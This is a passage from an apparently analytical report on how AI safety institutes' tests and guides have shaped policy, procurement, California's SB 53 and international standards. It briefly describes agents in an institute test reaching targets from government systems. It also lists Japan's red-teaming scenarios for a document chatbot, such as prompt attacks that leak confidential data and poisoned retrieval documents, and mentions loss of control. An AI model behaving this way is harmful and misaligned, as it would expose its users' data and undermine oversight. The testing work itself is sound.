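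This was an accident as well as a test result, because the institute had not set out to measure this behaviour. It therefore does not fit neatly into the sceptics' distinction between laboratory findings, which they say ministers can ignore, and public accidents, which they say ministers can't. In October Narayan promised stronger protections, and the government proposed its amendment on AI security incidents. Both followed a summer of accidents, including one inside the government's own institute.

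However, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave ministers much the same reasons to act. The institute's report might have made the danger seem more immediate, or given officials details that the companies had not shared. It was also awkward for ministers to cite, because the agents had reached their targets from government systems. Any evidence that ministers relied on the report would most likely be in their internal advice on the October amendment. The institute had already announced changes in response to the report.

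### What governments buy

Purchasing officials could use test results routinely, without waiting for an accident or a new law. The closest arrangement so far is an agreement that the US institute signed on 18 March 2026 with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes the agreement, which supports USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out AI tools and prepare to buy them.

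Under the agreement, the institute will help develop methods for assessing AI systems before agencies adopt them, and tools for measuring how well they work afterwards. MeriTalk reports that the institute will also choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests. GSA says the aim is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely.

The agreement promises methods but does not yet make any of them a condition of purchase. An agency could use the tests to choose between two chatbots without requiring either supplier to pass one. The AI Action Plan had already required the institute to publish resources for agencies' own evaluations, so the agreement partly carries out an existing mandate. GSA has separately added contract terms on AI, but ExecutiveGov describes these as rules for protecting government data, not for testing models.

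The White House's budget office set out federal policy on using and buying AI in two April 2025 memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22. GSA's *AI strategies and compliance plan* responds to them. The memoranda came out about six months before the first DeepSeek evaluation and almost a year before the GSA agreement, so they can't have drawn on either. Agencies could still adopt the institute's methods as they put the memoranda into practice.

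The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* appeared in 2020, three years before the UK's AI Safety Institute existed. Newer procurement guidance could refer officials to the institute's research or to Inspect, its free testing software, but it would adopt an institute method only if it directed buyers to run a particular test or ask suppliers for its results.

The DeepSeek bans are the purchasing rules closest to the institutes' subject, and they exclude products based on who made them. This makes them much simpler to apply, because a purchasing officer can look up a company's name but would struggle to judge how easily an attacker could hijack its model. But they also exclude a safer model from a banned company and allow a dangerous one from any other company.

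### American plans to vet new models

In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering vetting rules that reportedly resembled the British approach in some respects. The US institute also made new testing agreements that month, which meant that companies in both countries were voluntarily giving new models to government testers.

The Americans did not need to copy this from Britain, because the US institute had already signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under President Biden. The plans emerged only weeks after the Mythos results, which suggests another reason for them. Officials who knew what that model could do would have wanted to see the next one early, even if they had never looked at the British system. The British evaluation may have added to their concern, but they could also have heard about the model's abilities from Anthropic.

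The evidence that testers borrow from each other is firmer. The two institutes used The Last Ones, a British simulation, to evaluate Kimi K3, and CAISI ran its agent tests of DeepSeek V4 with Inspect, which is also British. Both reports therefore document an American government body using British methods. But sharing software does not commit the two governments to the same policy on who must submit a model or what should follow a bad result.

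By autumn the American approach looked less like the British one. The White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from British testers. Companies could presumably have refused, but the request suggests that the White House wanted a say in who received a model and when. The British institute's founders had wanted no responsibility for such decisions.

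## Where the International AI Safety Report has been used

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. Its best-documented influence on law was in California. An expert group working for the governor took its account of the risks from the report, and legislators drew on the group's work when they wrote SB 53. The report seems to have affected how Californians described the dangers of AI more than what the law requires of companies.

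### What the report is

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work since. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Shorter updates appear between editions, such as the second "key update" to the *International AI Safety Report* in November 2025.

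The latest edition has a writing team of more than 30 people, with guidance from over 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). An advisory panel, civil society groups and companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, comment on a draft, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The panel's members come from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China nominated a member, but the United States is not among the countries listed.

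The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the panel gives only technical feedback. Legislators therefore can't copy a rule from it, but they can take a definition, a way of sorting risks or a reason to act. Readers don't always notice that the report avoids recommendations. IISD, a Canadian think tank on sustainable development, said that the 2026 edition "recommends layering multiple approaches" to managing risk.

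### Is it institute work?

The UK institute's connection to the report is mainly administrative. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 edition's secretariat work for the UK institute, and the other five work for Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Crown owns the copyright. The British government commissioned the report, and the secretariat sits in the institute "to provide operational support", according to a press release from the report's Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

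People outside the institute are responsible for the report's content. None of the writers named in the 2026 edition lists the institute as an affiliation, and Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had "full discretion" over the text. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published on Bengio's website, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) trace the report's mandate to all the nations at Bletchley, not just Britain.

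The 2026 edition moved closer to the institute's interests. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, a year after British ministers had removed bias from the institute's scope. But Bengio attributes the change to a wide consultation and a wish to complement other reviews, and the edition still has a chapter on jobs, a subject well outside a security institute's usual work.

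The report is best described as independent work that the institute supports. If a rule-maker uses its risk categories, most of the credit should go to Bengio's team, and some to the institute for helping them publish. The institute's own research would deserve credit only if the rule-maker used a passage based on one of the institute's tests. Even then, the report summarises other people's studies, so the rule-maker might have found the same result without the report.

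### Summits, the United Nations and national governments

Summits gave the report its mandate and much of its audience. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, wrote that the coming AI summit in India would showcase it. The report also takes part of its focus from a summit text. To justify concentrating on the most capable systems, it quotes the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI.

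The UN also influences the report. It has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and Bengio and colleagues say the report's narrower scope helps the two avoid covering the same ground. A declaration or resolution would be evidence of the report's own influence if it adopted one of the report's findings, but would count only as a mention if it merely welcomed the report.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), an Australian government web page updated in June 2026, is a typical mention of the report. It names Australia's member of the advisory panel and summarises the findings, but does not connect them to any Australian policy. The forewords are similar. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote that the report is meant to help governments and others "shape national strategies", which is an aim rather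 than a result.

The EU code's drafters made more use of the report, since they consulted its interim edition when they chose which risks to include.

### California: from the international report to the state's experts

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to advise California on rules for advanced AI. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) describes their task as an "empirical, science-based" analysis of where the most capable models were heading and what risks they carried. Because they had to produce it within months, an existing international review would clearly have been useful to them.

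The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final text on 17 June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, write that to assess the state of the technology they "build directly upon" the international report. They used it in four ways:

- They quoted its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a possible future AI that matches or exceeds people on almost all cognitive tasks.
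- They sorted risks into its three categories. The first is malicious use, such as fraud or a biological attack. The second is malfunction, which includes unreliable answers and loss of control. The third is systemic risk, meaning harm from widespread use, such as lost jobs.
- They adopted its distinction between risks with established evidence, such as scams, and risks with "unclear but growing evidence". The second group consists of large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control.
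- They quoted its "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, while one that waits for proof may leave society unprepared.

Of these, the gaps in the evidence that the international report identified mattered most to the Californians' argument. Bommasani and colleagues write that the gaps "motivate" their interest in policies on transparency, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful events, because each would produce more evidence.

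The paper also draws on other sources for that response. It cites two other works for the idea of policies that generate evidence, and it relies heavily on historical cases, including the tobacco industry's suppression of research. Its newest evidence on weapons and cyberattacks comes from documents in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reported on their own models.

This first link is documented because the writers name the report and say what they took from it. But Bengio reviewed their draft, and the two lead writers, Bommasani and Singer, are both in the writing group of the international report's 2026 edition. As with the EU code, some of the people who used the report were also involved in producing it.

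### From the state's experts to SB 53

The second link is even better documented. In the findings that open the Act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) credits the working group with "sound principles for policy" and cites its report as evidence that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Several other findings closely follow the report's own list of principles:

| Subject | Principle in the California report | Finding in SB 53 |
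|---|---|---|
| Balance | Targeted interventions should balance benefits and material risks | Almost the same sentence |
| Incentives | A good evidence environment can protect consumers and reward leading safety practices | The same sentence, word for word |
| Instruments | Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information increase transparency | The same sentence without third-party evaluations |
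| Monitoring | Adverse event reporting helps to monitor AI after release | The same idea, with "incident" for "adverse event" |

The words missing from the third row are consistent with the bill's history. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a requirement for yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, to carry out the working group's advice on third-party assessment. Legislators had removed the requirement by September to address opponents' concerns.

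The law's backers also said that it drew on the California working group's report. Senator Scott Wiener told a hearing that he had "incorporated aspects" of the report, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. When the bill was signed, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) wrote that it "builds on recommendations" from the report. A letter from the bill's sponsors, in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), links most of the bill's main provisions to passages in the report. For one duty, to explain the reasoning behind a release, the letter gives the exact clause and the passage on which the sponsors say the clause is based.

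Wiener and the sponsors had a good reason to emphasise the connection. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, for lacking an empirical basis, and he would find it harder to reject one that followed his own experts' advice. But SB 1047 had required safety protocols before either report existed, so Wiener can't have got that idea from the experts. Wiener's own office presented SB 53 as codifying companies' voluntary commitments.

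The bill changed a great deal while the experts were working. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), collected 13 days before their draft came out, dealt only with a public computing cluster and whistleblower protections. By July it also required safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting. The experts' report probably helped Wiener bring some of these duties back in a form the governor would sign, though the experts may not have invented them.

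### Did anything from the international report reach the statute?

SB 53 does not name the international report. The likeliest sign of the report's influence is a finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Malicious uses and malfunctions are categories from the report. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the same three examples to the report, in the same order, along with effects on jobs, which SB 53's finding omits.

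The finding cites no source, so this link is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because, in the Senate's analysis of the bill, Wiener's office and the sponsors both quoted the California report's line about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Neither mentioned that the line summarised an international review.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the report more directly. Its analysis for a hearing on 16 July, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the report on the evidence dilemma on its first page. The committee's staff used the quotation to answer critics who thought the evidence was still too limited to justify regulation.

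The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the international report in at least seven footnotes of its analysis for a second hearing, on 11 September. The staff used the report for the definition of AGI, the three categories of risk, the evidence dilemma, a description of AI agents and forecasts of computing power. They gave page numbers, so they had presumably consulted the original. But their descriptions of the three categories are nearly identical to those in the California report, and use its term "foundation models" rather than the international report's usual "general-purpose AI". So even this direct citation seems to have come partly through the state's experts.

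| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| International report to California report | Named source, quotations and a stated reason for using it | Documented |
| California report to SB 53 | Named in the findings, with matching sentences and statements by the bill's author and sponsors | Documented |
| International report to the committee's analyses | Quotations and page references | Documented |
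| International report to SB 53's finding on risks | Matching terms and examples, through the California report | Inferred |
| International report to SB 53's duties | A shared argument that more evidence is needed | Weak |

The March version of the bill already listed the main dangers in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by a model acting with little human involvement, and models that evade control. Legislators later narrowed the wording and lowered the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The January 2025 edition was already public when AGORA collected the March version, so it could in principle have influenced the list, but the list resembles older concerns about AI just as closely. The California report came too late to have been the source of the list.

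### What a count of citations would measure

Measuring the International AI Safety Report's influence by counting citations gives very different results depending on what is counted. In California, three policy documents cite it (the California report and the two committee analyses), and the September analysis alone does so in at least seven footnotes. No California statute cites it, although one of SB 53's findings probably owes its wording to the International AI Safety Report.

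A search for the International AI Safety Report by its usual title would also miss most of the references by Bommasani and colleagues, who mostly call it the "International Scientific Report on AI". A simple count of references would give the Australian web page the same weight as an analysis that legislators read before a vote.

### Are the citations ornamental?

A sceptic could accept every documented link and still argue that the citations were symbolic use, because the committee's staff already had an argument and wanted a respected name to attach to it. The most exact borrowing, the definition of AGI, supports nothing in SB 53, because the Act has no provision on AGI. The staff could have answered the critics without the evidence dilemma, since Newsom had already written in his veto message that California could not wait for a catastrophe. The dilemma was hardly new either, since David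 Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar one in 1980.

The usual reply is that shared definitions are themselves an effect. If experts, legislators and campaigners sort risks in the same way, they can debate what to do without first debating what they mean. Some evidence for this comes from California, where the sponsors used the list of risks with growing evidence to explain which dangers the bill was for, and treated the incomplete evidence as a reason to require reporting. Otherwise they might have had to claim that the dangers were proven, which opponents could easily have disputed. This looks like conceptual use, which is the kind one would expect from a report that makes no recommendations.

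But the definitions are less widely shared than the reply implies. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon poses a "systemic risk". The international report classifies the same danger as malicious use, and its systemic risks are things like lost jobs. The report's categories have also changed. The committee's list of systemic risks in September 2025 included environmental harm, privacy and copyright, but the new edition dropped all three five months later.

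## Institutes in the international and European standards bodies

Laws can refer to technical standards, so institutes have reason to seek influence in the committees that write them. Some of the committees' projects draw on institute work, but host organisations and other agencies have done most of the traceable work. The best evidence of institute influence is Singapore's proposal for a planned specification on testing generative AI, which cites joint tests by the International Network, a Japanese guide and a British testing tool. A British code on AI security became a European standard in less than a year, but officials outside the British institute wrote and promoted it.

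### From proposal to publication

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI). In August 2024 Fort counted 39 participating members, which vote on drafts, and 26 observers. The full subcommittee meets twice a year. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release issued with another Singaporean agency, EnterpriseSG expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at the April 2026 meeting.

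A project usually starts when a national body proposes it and explains why it is needed. According to the proposal form for another AI project, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, proposals "without adequate justification" risk rejection. If enough participating members vote in favour and several promise to supply experts, SC 42 registers the project (stage 20.00 in ISO's numbering) and gives it to a working group.

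The experts write a draft and revise it as national bodies comment. A full international standard then needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, followed by a confirmation vote on the final text (ISO, 2026). A technical specification, which committees use for subjects where practice is still changing, can skip that wider ballot but has less authority than a full standard.

This takes years because every country can object at each round, and the working group has to deal with the objections. Even the last steps can take months. iTeh Standards, an online catalogue, dates the final draft of one AI testing specification to 26 May 2025, and ISO and the IEC published it in November.

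Organisations that are not national bodies can apply for liaison status, which lets them see drafts, send experts and comment, but not vote. This might suit the International Network, which belongs to no single country, although it might be too loose a group of agencies to qualify.

### Why institutes work through national bodies

Each country has only one seat in SC 42, so an institute has to work through its national body. In Britain the relevant BSI committee is ART/1, which is responsible for BSI's *PD ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025 Artificial intelligence* (2025), the British edition of an AI testing specification.

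Suppose the UK institute wanted an international method for measuring how long a jailbreak takes. Its staff would first have to convince ART/1, where companies also have a say. BSI would then propose the project, other countries would vote, and experts from several of them would rewrite the text. ISO would record Britain's vote as BSI's. The published standard might never mention the institute, so its absence from the text is only weak evidence that its staff had no part in the work.

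Institutes can take part in international standards work more directly where the national standards body belongs to the government, as EnterpriseSG does in Singapore. BSI and its American counterpart are private organisations. This difference may be one reason why Asian governments and research institutes are so prominent in the testing projects.

### Which of Fort's models has happened

Fort expected institutes to use more than one of her three models at once. The International Network has come closest to the first, in which allied countries' institutes agree on standards among themselves. Its members ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, and in July 2026 it published a document on best practice in evaluations. These are shared methods and advice that nobody has to follow. Fort suggested that such a group could later submit its work to SC 42 to turn it into an international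 standard. The network has not done so as a body, but one member's government has used the joint tests to support a proposal there.

Fort also considered an agreement between the United States and China, and named two Chinese organisations that could act as the American institute's counterparts. There is no public sign of such an agreement. She suggested incident response as a subject, but the American institute wrote its incident practices only with American agencies. American and Chinese experts still meet in SC 42, which falls under her third model.

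That third model, working through SC 42, is the only one to have produced formal standards projects visibly linked to institutes. Fort thought it would suit shared terminology and technical interfaces, but that a small group of allies would agree on test methods more easily. Test methods have nevertheless gone to SC 42. One advantage is that countries outside the network, including China, can vote on them.

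### Who leads the projects

The table shows the main projects with a plausible connection to institutes, plus the British security code for comparison.

| Document | Subject | Who led it | Stage | Link to an institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of AI testing | ETRI, South Korea, with a testing company | Published 3 November 2025 | ETRI houses the Korean institute, but the work is older |
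| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | ETRI | Registered April 2025; target December 2027 | Same host; no named institute role |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Testing text-based generative AI | Singapore | Proposal vote closed June 2025; still at stage 20.00 in June 2026 | Proposal cites institutes' practice, a guide and tools |
| NIST zero draft | Public documentation of models and data | NIST's standards staff | Public draft, July 2026 | None named |
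| NIST zero draft | Testing and evaluation | NIST's standards staff | Outline, July 2025 | None named |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | AI cyber security | British science department and cyber agency | Adopted December 2025 | None found |

**South Korea.** ETRI, a large public research institute for electronics and telecommunications, led work on the first specification in the series. Jeon Jong Hong, a principal researcher at ETRI, proposed it and edited it with Stuart Reid of STA Testing Consulting, a company that came out of ETRI. The specification adapts existing software-testing standards to AI, adding, for example, tests of training data and checks for "drift", the decline in a model's performance as the world changes.

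This specification took five years and grew out of government-funded projects on AI in medical devices. South Korea's AI safety institute opened inside ETRI only in November 2024, so it can't have started the work. Jeon also works in ETRI's standards section, not in the institute.

The institute is more likely to have influenced the red-teaming project, because that project began in March 2025, after the institute opened. *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards body (ISS), describes guidance on choosing objectives, planning and running the tests, and reporting the results, for all types of AI system. Jeon is the editor of this project too. His colleagues at the institute may well have advised him, but ETRI does not mention them in its account. In August 2026 DIN, the German standards body, still listed the project as an approved work item, the status it had when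 SC 42 registered it 16 months earlier.

Jeon also sits on South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee, so his standards work could influence Korean policy without going through the institute.

**Singapore.** EnterpriseSG announced in April 2026 that Singapore had "put forward" a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8. The vote on the proposal had already closed on 10 June 2025, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. ISO lists the document as a technical specification and reports that a working group has prepared a draft.

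BSI published the proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*, for comment. It argues that existing standards give only general advice on testing and that companies need consistent methods for testing chatbots and similar systems. The planned document would cover both red teaming and benchmarking, and the proposal describes combining such methods as "in line with the practices of AI Safety Institutes". It cites as examples the International Network's two joint tests and the Japanese institute's red-teaming guide. It also names two free testing tools, Singapore's Moonshot and the UK institute's Inspect.

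The standard's proposers cited specific institute work to justify the document's scope, which is a modest but documented example of uptake. They also limited red teaming to attacks made through prompts, partly because governments and companies mostly tested models that way. This excludes attacks such as poisoning a model's training data.

This is limited evidence of the institutes' influence. Proposers have to justify a new project, so they would look for respectable examples of a method they already wanted to standardise. Singapore belongs to the International Network and was partly citing its own work. The proposers also say that industry and universities use red teaming, so the institutes were not the only possible source.

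EnterpriseSG instead says the standard builds on earlier testing frameworks from the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency behind the AI Verify toolkit. It mentions Singapore's AI safety institute only later, in a general paragraph about trusted AI. The two accounts are compatible, because the agency could have supplied the main methods while the network's tests helped show that other governments worked in a similar way.

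The planned specification also differs in emphasis from most institute research. Its proposers are mainly concerned with false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data in everyday products, though they mention misuse too. They chose not to set technical figures such as a minimum number of prompts. This should keep the document from going out of date quickly, but a regulator that adopted it would still have to decide how much testing was enough.

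**The United States.** NIST is writing "zero drafts", detailed texts that it plans to submit to standards bodies as proposals for new standards. It first asks for views on a topic, then publishes an outline and a draft, and revises the draft before submitting it. The standards body can still change the text. NIST hopes this approach will bring in people who rarely join standards committees and save time once the formal work begins.

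NIST offered four topics for its drafts and chose two. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first full draft, suggests what developers should publish about their models and data. NIST took comments on it until 16 September 2026. NIST published an outline on the other topic, testing and evaluation, in July 2025 but had no full draft a year later. At the end of July 2026, NIST still described submission to a standards body as a future step for both.

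NIST plans the testing draft as a general framework that does not focus on particular tests, although this draft would be the natural place for the US institute's methods. The drafts also come from a different part of NIST from the institute. Jesse Dunietz, who presented the project in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, leads NIST's AI Standards and Guidelines Group. He lists NIST's AI consortium among the sources of advice, and this appears to be the consortium that NIST originally created around the institute. Its members could have passed on what they learned there. The zero drafts are at most evidence of NIST's potential influence, since no standards body has adopted one yet.

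**Britain.** The OECD entry on the UK institute credits it with contributing to international standards through several organisations, including SC 42. The entry names no project, document or member of staff, so this is claimed influence. It also dates the institute's new name to January 2025, a month too early, which suggests nobody checked the entry closely. The institute may have contributed through BSI without a public record. The strongest evidence of its influence in SC 42 is Singapore's reference to Inspect.

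### Standards for the EU's AI Act

Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write most of the standards for the AI Act through their committee JTC 21. National standards bodies vote there too, and BSI kept its membership after Britain left the EU. Working groups prepare a draft, each national body collects comments in a public enquiry, and the members normally hold a final vote in which larger countries have more weight. Members must then publish the standard at home and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

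The European Commission must also check that a harmonised standard fits the law before citing it in the Official Journal. ETRI presents its testing specification as useful for the AI Act, but an ISO document gives companies no presumption of compliance by itself. However, CEN and CENELEC can adopt ISO texts, so a method agreed in SC 42 could reach European law that way.

In 2023 the Commission requested AI Act standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cyber security, for "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025. The first draft, on quality management (prEN 18286), reached public enquiry that October. CEN and CENELEC agreed to let some late drafts skip the final vote.

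General-purpose models are not among the ten subjects, so the standards work closest to completion is the least relevant to what most institutes test. The Act also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and lets developers rely on the EU code until one exists.

No AI safety institute appears to lead any of JTC 21's work. Fort describes the EU's AI Office as overseeing the work, but it does so on behalf of the Commission, which ordered the standards and will judge them. The most likely participants from an institute are French. France's institute is a partnership of existing organisations, including the computer science institute Inria and the testing laboratory LNE, whose experts have worked on AI standards for years. As in South Korea, their involvement began before the institute existed, and they would probably have taken part without it.

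### A British code that became a European standard

ETSI, the third European standards organisation, began in telecommunications, and companies and government departments can join it directly. In April 2025 it published a technical specification on AI cyber security that closely follows a British code of practice, and by the end of the year it had turned the specification into a full European standard.

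The work began with guidelines for secure AI that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart, CISA, published in November 2023. Agencies from many other countries endorsed them. The British science department, DSIT, based a draft code on the guidelines and consulted on it from May to August 2024. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* records 12 workshops and 123 responses.

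DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reported that 80% of those who answered supported the department's plan to publish a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI. Some opponents saw no need for another standard, while others wanted compulsory rules at once. DSIT said it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast.

Many respondents also asked for more detailed advice. DSIT commissioned a security specialist, John Sotiropoulos, to write an implementation guide, and its officials reviewed each version with the NCSC. Ministers published the guide and the final code on 31 January 2025. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) already listed the numbers of the two ETSI documents that the code and guide were meant to become.

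ETSI finished the specification, TS 104 223, on 15 April, less than 11 weeks later. Its 13 principles are nearly identical to the British ones. DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) tells organisations to "Document your data, models and prompts". In ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models* (2025), the same principle is "Document data, models and prompts".

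The text had to go to national standards bodies for comment and a vote before it could become a European standard, EN 304 223. DSIT, BSI and the AI Standards Hub, a British organisation that helps people take part in standards work, gathered views during the consultation on the draft. ETSI released the approved standard in December 2025, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

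The evidence of influence here is about as strong as such evidence can be. The wording of ETSI's text matches that of DSIT's code, officials announced in advance that they would submit the code, and Issy Hall of DSIT describes the same sequence in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. ETSI's text is now influencing the code in turn, because DSIT promised to update the code to match it.

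The UK institute is missing from this account, although it was part of DSIT at the time. ETSI's list of 21 main references includes the NCSC guidelines, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but no institute publication. Even the British code's principle on testing and evaluation cites the NCSC, Google, Nvidia and others, but not the institute. Peter Kyle's foreword to the government response mentions the institute only in connection with the promised AI bill. The institute's staff might have commented on drafts inside the department, but they did not take the code to ETSI.

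An institute could imitate several things that helped the code. DSIT brought ETSI a finished text that already used "shall" and "should" as formal standards do. Foreign agencies had endorsed the guidelines on which the text was based. DSIT could also approach ETSI without first persuading a national committee, and get a specification published before the slower vote on a European standard.

The code's subject also helped, and that advantage is harder to reproduce. Much of the code applies established security practice to AI, such as keeping an inventory of assets, limiting access and fixing known flaws. Experts agree far less about how to show that a model can't help someone build a weapon, or how long a red team should keep trying. The UK institute's February 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards might be able to follow the same route. But someone would first have to turn them into requirements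 that an auditor could check, and an official would have to spend a year or more getting them adopted.

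## Japan and South Korea: testing guides, procurement and a statute

Japan's AI safety institute writes testing guides that companies and purchasing offices can choose whether to use. South Korea has a law that provides for an institute and lets a ministry set the technical details of a binding safety duty. The Japanese guides clearly draw on government policy and foreign institutes' work, and engineers at large companies have read at least one of them. There is less evidence that the guides changed anyone's rules. The South Korean institute opened too late to have inspired the law, though it could still affect how the law works in practice.

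### Japan's guide to evaluation

The Japanese institute published its evaluation guide in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025 and July 2026. The current edition, AISI Japan's *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), is meant for companies that develop AI systems or build them into products. It covers systems that contain a large language model, including agents. It covers their effects on users and on anything the systems connect to, such as databases, but not on wider society.

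The institute starts from six values: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It uses them to derive "perspectives", each of which describes a state the company should aim for and gives examples of what to check.

| Perspective | Example of what to check |
|---|---|
| Harmful output | Whether the system copes with a text and a picture that are harmless alone but harmful together |
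| False information and manipulation | Whether something checks the facts before the system answers |
| Fairness and inclusion | Whether pictures of people in a given job are free of bias by sex, age or race |
| High-risk or unintended use | Whether an agent makes clear to users that it is a machine |
| Privacy | Whether the system refuses to identify someone from a photograph |
| Security | Whether defences against malicious instructions also work when the text is inside an image |
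| Explainability | Whether staff can see an agent's goal changing over several steps |
| Robustness | Whether the system stays stable when it receives garbled or blurred input |
| Data quality | Whether the company keeps track of where training data came from |
| Verifiability | Whether people can check the system at every stage from training to use |
| Observation and control (added in 2026) | Whether staff can see and stop an agent that deletes files or gives itself more privileges |

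The manager responsible for building a model runs these checks during development, and the manager who puts it into a product runs them again. They should repeat the checks over time. The institute also recommends using experts who did not work on the system, to make the evaluation more independent.

The last perspective applies only to agents. To write it, the institute collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications and sorted the risks by the part of an agent involved and the possible harm. It also added questions about agents to eight of the ten older perspectives.

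### Fifteen steps and a chatbot

AISI Japan's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out 15 steps for companies that want to test their own systems by attacking them. The institute published it a week after the first evaluation guide and revised it in March 2025.

In the first five steps, the system's managers propose the exercise, get approval and find a budget, and a red team writes the plan. The team needs someone who can carry out attacks and someone who understands AI systems. A company with no attacker on staff can hire one. The team warns the people who monitor the company's network to expect alerts, and agrees whom to contact if something breaks.

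In steps 6 to 10, the team works out what could go wrong, designs attacks, carries them out and keeps records. It then deletes its test accounts and restores any defences it had relaxed. In the last five steps, the attackers report their findings, and the managers write a final report and a plan for improvements. Someone later checks that the fixes work, if necessary by repeating the attacks.

For the revised edition, AISI Japan tried the method on a chatbot that answers employees' questions from a company's internal documents. The chatbot first searches a database, then passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. The institute explains how it applied the method in an annex.

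The team first rated how much each perspective mattered for this chatbot: high for harmful output, false information and security; medium for privacy and robustness; and low for fairness and high-risk use. The exercise did not cover three other perspectives, including data quality, because the guide does not use red teaming to assess them.

Next the team wrote seven risk scenarios:

- a malicious prompt makes the chatbot reveal confidential information
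- someone plants false documents in its database
- an attacker overloads it until it stops working
- a malicious prompt makes it give harmful or discriminatory answers
- a mismatch in access rights lets employees read documents they should not see
- an administrator uploads a restricted document by mistake
- garbled input makes its answers unstable

The annex offers a simple way to rank such scenarios. The team scores the feasibility of an attack from 1 to 3, does the same for its impact, and adds the two:

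overall risk = feasibility + impact

A total of 5 or 6 is high, and the company should address the risk in the current system. At 3 or 4, the fix can wait until the company next replaces the system, and at 2 no action is needed. Planting false documents requires some technical knowledge and access to the update process, so its feasibility is 2. It could undermine trust in every answer, so its impact is 3 and the total is 5. Garbled input scores 2 for both feasibility and impact, for a total of 4.

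The team tested six of the seven scenarios. It left out the one about access rights after lowering its estimate of feasibility, apparently because the chatbot did not manage access rights and so gave an attacker nothing to bypass.

This scoring works better for an office chatbot than for the dangers that most concern the British and American institutes. A very difficult attack with disastrous results would score 1 + 3 = 4, the same score as garbled input. The institute says organisations may use their own formula, and a company worried about biological weapons would need one that gives much more weight to impact.

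### Where the guides came from

Both guides build on the AI Guidelines for Business, a voluntary code that two Japanese ministries published in April 2024. The institute took its six values from the code's common principles. If the guidelines and the guides use the same language about fairness or privacy, the institute most likely borrowed it from the ministries.

The institute is unusually open about its other sources. For the evaluation guide, it lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, two Singaporean publications and the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report. It also surveyed testing tools, including Britain's Inspect. It cites the British institute's founding paper when explaining what "AI safety" covers, so this is a small but documented case of one institute using another's text.

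The Japanese institute's sources for its red-teaming guide include NIST AI 800-1, the American draft on misuse risk that never became final. The draft was therefore of some use abroad, but the institute does not say which passages it drew on. The institute also studied red teaming at Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, so a Japanese rule that resembled the guide might reflect those companies' practices as much as any government body's work.

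### Who in Japan has taken them up

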